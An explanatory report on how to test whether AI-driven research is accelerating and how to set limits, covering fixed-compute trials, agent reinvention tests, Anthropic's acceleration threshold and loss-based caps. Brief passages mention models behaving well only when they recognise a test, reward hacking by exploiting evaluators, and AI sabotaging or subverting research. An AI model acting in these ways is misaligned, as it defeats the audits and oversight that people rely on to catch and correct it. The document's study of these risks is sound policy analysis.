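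METR's second trial of developers was unreliable because people objected to working without AI. They would probably object less to using an older model. METR's proposed fixes for that trial would help here too. Shorter, more intense experiments with higher pay should improve compliance. Assigning each person to a single condition stops them from holding back tasks, but it makes refusals a bigger problem and the results less precise.

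The trial could underestimate the newer model if people have had only a few weeks to learn how to use it. It could overestimate the model's value if the teams count finished tasks instead of discoveries that improve the next model. METR (2026), drawing lessons from a randomised trial of AI help in laboratory biology, also warns that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. Both models might be obsolete by the time the results arrived. The gain per index point would still be useful, especially if the laboratory repeated the trial to see whether the gain was rising.

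### Holding training compute fixed

A laboratory could repeat a training run of the same size every six months, using its newest methods and data each time. The series would soon become cheap compared with the largest runs. Those have grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate a run that matches the largest today would be only about a twentieth the size of the largest in two years.

If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the fifth would take about four and a half months with a total elasticity of 1.1, which sustains acceleration, and almost seven months with 0.95, which slows progress. The laboratory would need more than two years to see this difference, though a stronger loop would be detectable sooner.

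The cheap version is seriously flawed because the company's staff and experimental compute would keep growing, and methods might improve faster only for that reason. A stricter version would give a separate research group a fixed number of people and chips. The group would have to use only models it had trained itself, because better models from the rest of the company would also be an outside input. This version comes closest to testing self-sustaining acceleration directly, but the company would have to pay good researchers for work that would fall behind its main programme.

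A fixed budget can also hide progress, because some methods help only large models. Running the series at two or three sizes would reveal this. Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that researchers have been finding methods suited to large scale because they expected bigger computers. If so, the first results after a freeze would be too pessimistic, since researchers would need time to find methods that suit the fixed budget.

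### Asking agents to reinvent recent discoveries

Epoch AI's trial, in which agents tried to match a recent training method, covered only one discovery. Testing for acceleration would require many discoveries and several generations of agents. Researchers could collect 30 methods published after the agents' training cutoffs, ranging from small adjustments to major inventions. Each agent would get the original problem, a fixed budget and no internet access, and its score would be the share of the original method's gain that it achieved.

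If self-improvement accelerates, each generation should recover more of the major inventions at the same cost. If gains are limited, agents should keep getting better at small adjustments but stall on methods that need a new idea. With three attempts at each method and the 3,000 hours of GPU time that Epoch AI allowed, testing one generation would take 270,000 GPU hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, the GPU time would cost less than $700,000. An outside organisation could afford that plus the cost of running the agents.

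The main danger is that the agents have already seen the answers, as Epoch AI's two newer models probably had. Each method soon enters the training data of later models, so every generation needs a new set of problems, which may be harder or easier than the last. If the set contains only solved problems, the agent also knows that each one has a solution. Including problems that people failed to solve would help. It would also help to give the same problems and budget to researchers who hadn't read the papers, because nobody knows how many of the methods a typical human team would find.

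Even a perfect score would not fully settle the question, because agents might reinvent everything from last year while the difficulty of new discoveries grows faster than the agents improve.

### Registering a forecast before training

Before a training run begins, a laboratory could give an outside body a sealed forecast of the new model's loss and benchmark scores, along with the planned compute. People who expect steady growth and people who expect acceleration would add their own forecasts. This would take a few days of staff time.

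One result would rarely be enough to separate the two views. Suppose the rival forecasts are 170 and 173 points, and each side expects an error of about 3 points. A score of 173 would be 1.65 times as likely under the second forecast, which would raise someone's confidence in that forecast from 50% to 62%. Four such results would raise it to 88%, if the errors were independent. The same records would also test the claim that speed is inherently unpredictable. That claim can be true only if even forecasters who know the laboratory's plans make large errors in both directions.

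The forecasts should cover several measures, because pretraining loss leaves out the gains from later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so a prediction of o3's score from its loss alone would have been wrong by about 22 points.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave a median of 8%. Researchers will have to wait years to score those forecasts, but they can score a forecast for the next model in months.

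A laboratory could make its forecasts look good by choosing which model counts as the next generation, delaying a release or training for the chosen tests. The outside body should therefore fix the rules in advance and keep some tests secret. Independent scoring matters even when nobody cheats, because outside reviewers may reach different conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

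### What laboratories could publish

AI labs already hold much of the data that would narrow estimates of loop strength. The table shows the most useful items from Cunningham and colleagues' list.

| Data to publish | What outsiders could then estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including later training | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
| Efficiency gains measured at several model sizes | How much progress would continue on fixed compute |
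| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI, over time | How fast research effort is growing, and so the return to research |
| The share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's contribution to discovery, instead of to code |
| Progress per dollar from agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | Where agents are better value, and how quickly their gains run out |

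Measuring the share of research spending that goes to running AI would be particularly informative. In one version of the model, a one-point rise in the index makes each unit of AI computing about 15% to 30% more useful. If running AI accounts for a tenth of research spending, that rise adds only 1.5% to 3% to total research effort. The share would have to be at least half for the rise to reach the 15% threshold. This calculation assumes that laboratories spend their money efficiently. The 15% to 30% estimate combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, so a test would have to measure it again.

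*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for the wider purpose of tracking how much of AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work.

| Type | Metrics | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. AI scores on research tasks; 2. AI compared with people and mixed teams; 3. whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; 4. tests for misaligned behaviour; 5. yearly savings in compute | They can run 1, 2 and 4 on released models and estimate 5. They need company access for 3. |
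| Surveys | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity; 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | They can write the questions, but the company controls who answers. |
| Operations | 8. How researchers spend their time; 9. defects in AI's work and when people found them; 10. real attempts by AI to subvert research | They can build time-tracking tools for 8, but the records are internal. |
| Organisation | 11. Number and performance of researchers; 12. compute by type of use; 13. compute as a share of research spending; 14. what AI may do without approval | They can roughly estimate headcount and 12 from public sources. The rest needs company data. |

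Most of these metrics track how much of the work AI does, which can rise under either view. Compute savings come closest to measuring progress directly, but Chan and colleagues warn that the figure doesn't separate better algorithms from better data or larger training runs. It is much more useful alongside headcount and compute use, which show whether outside inputs were also growing.

Headcount alone is ambiguous because AI might lower it by replacing researchers or raise it by making the remaining human work more valuable. Chan and colleagues also describe a case in which AI does every task except one, such as setting the direction of research. The metrics would then show almost complete automation but little acceleration. If AI learned the last task, progress could become much faster while the metrics barely changed.

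Many of the metrics also describe automation that has already happened. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and a company that feared government intervention might understate its automation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations collect some of the data under contract, and that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive figures, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

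### Updating on a result

It would count against self-sustaining acceleration if each doubling at fixed compute took longer than the last at every model size tested, or if teams with a newer model gained far less than 15% per index point, with no increase from one trial to the next. The opposite results would count against the view that gains are limited, and the strongest evidence would be a research group with fixed staff and chips that kept speeding up for four or five generations. Each test covers only part of the loop, so one favourable result could not establish acceleration, but a firm bottleneck in any essential part could rule it out for the time being.

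The next event to watch for may be a second steepening. As nostalgebraist pointed out, OpenAI and Anthropic have each had only one roughly twofold speed-up on the public capability index. Suppose one company's scores begin to rise faster again while its training compute keeps growing at the same rate. The following calculation shows how someone could update on that. **All the starting probabilities and likelihoods are invented.**

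| Explanation of the first speed-up | Probability before | Chance of a second steepening | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.65 |
| Temporary spurt | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.27 |
| Measurement artefact | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.07 |

The last column shows each product divided by their total, 0.275. If the agreed period passes with no second steepening, the same numbers give probabilities of 0.17 for self-sustaining acceleration, 0.59 for a spurt and 0.25 for an artefact.

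The answer depends most on how likely a second spurt is. Someone who thinks laboratories often find techniques as important as reasoning training might put it at 0.4 instead of 0.15. A second steepening would then leave the probability of acceleration at 0.45 and of a spurt at 0.50. Writing down these likelihoods before seeing the result makes it harder for people to decide afterwards that their own view predicted it. A steepening that appears on two indexes should not be counted twice if they share many of their tests.

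### Evidence that hardly separates the views

A very high share of AI-written code is likely under all three explanations, so this much-discussed measure does little to distinguish them. If the probability of such a share is 0.95 under self-sustaining acceleration and 0.90 under each of the other two, observing it raises the probability of self-sustaining acceleration only from 0.30 to 0.31.

The amount of code is slightly more informative. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several economic models to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. All the models imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, the result is an estimate of uplift and doesn't measure loop strength.

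Staff surveys have the same limitation and other problems too. METR (2026) judged that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A record benchmark score or a famous proof shows that AI has become more capable, which almost everyone in the dispute already expected. Such results become useful when someone has predicted their size and date, or when they come from a comparison that holds people and chips fixed.

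## Setting limits when forecasts are unreliable

Laboratories will keep training stronger models while researchers run such tests, so companies and governments have to set limits before anyone knows how strong the feedback loop is. People can sometimes manage a process they can't forecast. A driver in fog can't see where the road goes but can still drive safely if the car can stop within the distance the driver can see. Managing AI safely likewise depends on how far ahead people can foresee its development and how long they need to stop it.

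### How far off forecasts have been

Most forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts were more accurate but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it slightly.

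Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Todd was right that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents would all keep producing gains, but underestimated the size of those gains.

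By contrast, the scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July, a preliminary update raised this to 75%. At 65%, a development predicted to take a year takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. The scenario has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In November, the project changed its forecast to earlier dates, mainly because of evidence that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

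Mowshowitz puts the doubling of Anthropic's pace several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. If that is right, its forecasters overestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise but underestimated how quickly AI would speed up research.

In METR's 2025 study, experts put the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029 at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 8%. METR's later assessment of Anthropic doesn't settle the forecast, because it covers only one company and well-specified tasks. If the pace does triple, the experts' forecast will have been closer, but both groups will have considered the tripling unlikely.

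### Whether forecasters can correct their errors

These records look more like bias than inherent unpredictability, since most groups erred in the same direction and can correct for it. Todd suggests that when company leaders predict something for six months from now, we should expect it in six to 18 months. That range is wide but still useful for planning.

However, the evidence for a stable bias is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because the errors may not be independent. The forecasts all cover roughly the same period, and many may have failed for the same reason, such as underestimating what reinforcement learning could do.

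A simple correction would also fail if progress kept accelerating. In the growth model with a total elasticity E of 1.2, efficiency first doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before. A forecaster who expects every doubling to take six months predicts an eightfold rise after 18 months, but the actual rise is about 12-fold. If they then multiply all their forecasts by 1.5, their forecast for 36 months goes from a 64-fold rise to a 96-fold rise, but the actual rise is about 1,800-fold. They need a different model, and they may not realise this until the error is large.

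Recent measurements can be more useful than old forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by at most 1.3 times this year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, about six weeks before METR's assessment put it near 2. A regulator who read that document in September would have been closer to METR's figure than one who relied on expert opinion from the start of the year.

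### How much warning a response needs

To manage AI progress without a good long-range forecast, people need a warning sign they can measure, enough time to respond, and the power to stop development. The growth model can help with the second requirement.

Suppose a warning appears today and a government passes a rule that takes effect in 18 months. If E is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.2 months, the third 4.5 and the fourth 4.0. The third doubling ends after 15.8 months and the fourth after 19.7, so the rule takes effect between them. The table compares this case with steady and slowing growth.

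| E | Rise in efficiency after 18 months | After 36 months | Next doubling, starting at month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.5-fold | 46-fold | 7.3 months |
| 1.0 | 8-fold | 64-fold | 6.0 months |
| 1.2 | 12-fold | 1,800-fold | 1.3 months |

When the rule takes effect, the three cases still look fairly similar, so officials could write a sensible first rule without knowing which case they are in. The difference becomes critical if the rule proves too weak and takes another 18 months to replace, because by then efficiency in the fastest case doubles about every six weeks.

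By the same calculation, if a rule takes 18 months to put in place, the warning must come when efficiency is at a twelfth of the dangerous level for the rule to start in time. If the warning also takes four months to reach decision-makers, it must come at one twenty-fifth of that level. By contrast, a company might need a week to halt a training run, and efficiency would rise by less than 3% in that time.

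Governments can therefore gain a lot of time by doing the slow work before a warning comes, such as passing a law that lets an agency stop a training run. Deciding which level counts as dangerous is still a problem, because nobody knows which abilities a given rise in efficiency will bring.

### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Anthropic has a formal warning sign in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. Cotra describes the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in the version that took effect in July 2026. It has two conditions:

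- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
- AI automating research is a plausible cause of the increase, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Counting expected progress lets the company act before the speed-up is visible in finished models. But the warning then depends on the company's own forecast, and people can disagree about both conditions.

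Whether the first condition is met depends on the baseline. If a company's models now gain 28 index points a year, their pace has doubled from a baseline of 14 points, but not from one of 17. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a relatively slow period before late 2025 could make Anthropic's later speed-up look larger than it is.

The second depends on how much of the speed-up has to come from AI. If AI caused 80% of the increase that METR measured, its contribution alone would raise the pace to only about 1.7 times the baseline. Anthropic would not have reached the threshold if AI must account for a full doubling, but it could be said to have nearly reached it if AI need only be a plausible main cause.

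METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning about this risk in its review of the February 2026 risk report. METR agreed that catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very unlikely, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic's argument omitted the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The company had also counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR recommended reporting more leading indicators, which change before the danger arrives.

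By August, some of Anthropic's existing indicators were no longer useful. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models now scored near the maximum on its best task-based tests.

The public version of the August report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

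In its November review, METR judged that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but might already have crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give early warning, while the risk is still low.

Nobody can measure a speed-up in research precisely enough to tell 1.97 times from 2. Suppose estimates typically miss the true value by 0.4 in either direction. If the true speed-up is exactly 2, a company that acts only on estimates above 2 will fail to act half the time. To act nine times out of ten, it has to set the trigger at about 1.5. A true speed-up of 1.3 would then cause a false alarm about 30% of the time. That rate is acceptable if an alarm leads to a closer review, but disruptive if it halts all training, so a company could use a low trigger for the review and a higher one for the halt.

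Anthropic's public position changed quickly in November. In a filing for its planned sale of shares, it first said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra used METR's report to argue that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

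If the mid-July models had crossed the threshold, this statement came almost four months late. In the example with E at 1.2, efficiency rises by more than half in that time. The delay is one reason to count time from when a company's staff first use a model. Brinsa points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. METR had the dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees, but it did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

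The redactions in METR's assessment also made it hard for outsiders to check the warning. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged this problem but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Both concerns are reasonable, and they are a good reason to give several independent evaluators access to evidence the company can't safely publish.

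Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. The oversight measure may be more useful for setting limits than AI's share of the research, because it concerns whether people could notice a problem and intervene. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such measures from inside the company.

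### Limiting models by their pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes to limit the models themselves instead of the speed of progress. Developers would agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

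This plan rests partly on unpredictability, which is a reason to stop before the loss gets much lower. Pachocki does not know which transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. Yudkowsky, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This unpredictability also means nobody can show that a model at 0.70 is safe and one at 0.68 is not.

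A limit on loss has practical advantages. It applies regardless of how much of the research AI performs. It also reflects better training methods, which a limit on each model's training compute would not account for, and much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Because loss follows fairly smooth scaling laws, a developer could often predict that a planned run would cross the limit and cancel it.

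Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. If one model has an average loss of 0.70, an equally good model that divides the same file into 25% more tokens has a loss of 0.56. Only the second model appears to have crossed a limit of 0.69.

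Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were not hard. Another obstacle is that the companies test on different private data. An outside body could test every model on one shared sample, but it would have to keep the sample secret so that nobody trained on it.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it could block the wrong model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while its reasoning model o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

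A cap on pretraining could also lead laboratories to scale up reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan expects this shift, which "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). One concern is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, and a model can sometimes score well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator.

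Companies might also manipulate the number. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argued that a developer could make a model's loss worse with almost no harm to its useful abilities. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that a developer could easily make it worse on a particular dataset on purpose. Both think a limit that covers only pretraining is insufficient.

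Stein-Perlman also objected that researchers would keep discovering better methods while the limit held back finished models. If efficiency triples every year, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, methods would be nine times as efficient after two years at the limit. The first large training run after the limit ended could use all those discoveries at once. The limit would then have replaced several smaller steps with one large jump, although people would have had two years to prepare.

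Stein-Perlman prefers to cap compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the compute that companies spend on improving AI capabilities. They propose rules for classifying each use of compute, and would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They ignore activities that need very little compute. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but it would also restrict safety research and public access to models.

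A compute cap works less well if thinking can easily replace experiments. Even then, cutting experimental compute to a tenth would more than halve research effort, and the reduction would be larger if the cap also covered the chips that run AI researchers. But methods would still improve, so researchers would get more out of the permitted compute over time. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap or accept that progress would continue.

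Several measures together would be harder to evade than any one of them. Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements, and Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. But using more measures also produces more false alarms. If a company must stop when any of four independent measures crosses its limit, and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%.

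### Moving in small, checked steps

A developer can do without long-range forecasts by moving in small steps and checking each one before taking the next. Suppose a laboratory stops development for two months of tests after every doubling of algorithmic efficiency. However strong the feedback, it can complete at most six doublings a year, a 64-fold rise. If it stops for six months each time, the rise can't exceed fourfold a year. Either pause prevents efficiency from becoming infinite in finite time, and the laboratory doesn't need to know the value of E to be sure of this.

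This guarantee fails if research continues during the tests, because the laboratory would accumulate discoveries and the next step could be much larger than a doubling. The laboratory therefore has to pause the search for new methods too, or introduce the accumulated discoveries a few at a time.

The tests also have to detect the problems that matter. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them, and the main ways of auditing their behaviour to work less well. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it can pass the tests at every step, so taking smaller steps doesn't help much.

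A step may also be small on one measure and large on another, as when a slight fall in loss brings an ability that nobody thought to test for. Laboratories can reduce this risk by restricting a new model's access, and their own staff's use of it, while they look for unexpected abilities. The restrictions need to cover staff because a model can do harm or influence its successor before its public release.

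The approach can also fail under competition, because a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and the gap is larger when feedback is stronger. Suppose two equally advanced laboratories have E at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months. One stops for two months after every six months of development, and the other never stops. After two years, the first has had 18 months of development and its efficiency has risen 12-fold, while its rival's has risen 38-fold. With steady exponential growth, the figures would be 8-fold and 16-fold.

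Companies can still choose to pause despite the competitive disadvantage, at least once. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, "at a real competitive cost". Their essay mentions no outside verifier or government overseer. The pause is evidence that a leading company can stop, but not that it would do so repeatedly or wait for its rivals to reach the same standard. A common limit would reduce the disadvantage if each company could confirm that the others were obeying it.

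A laboratory that stops has to know when it may continue. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone can currently get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or will find a way to soon. Pachocki's plan depends on a concrete milestone for this reason, but a monitoring method to succeed reading models' reasoning is still only an example of such a milestone. Developers would need to agree in advance on what such a monitor must catch, how often it may fail, and who will test it.
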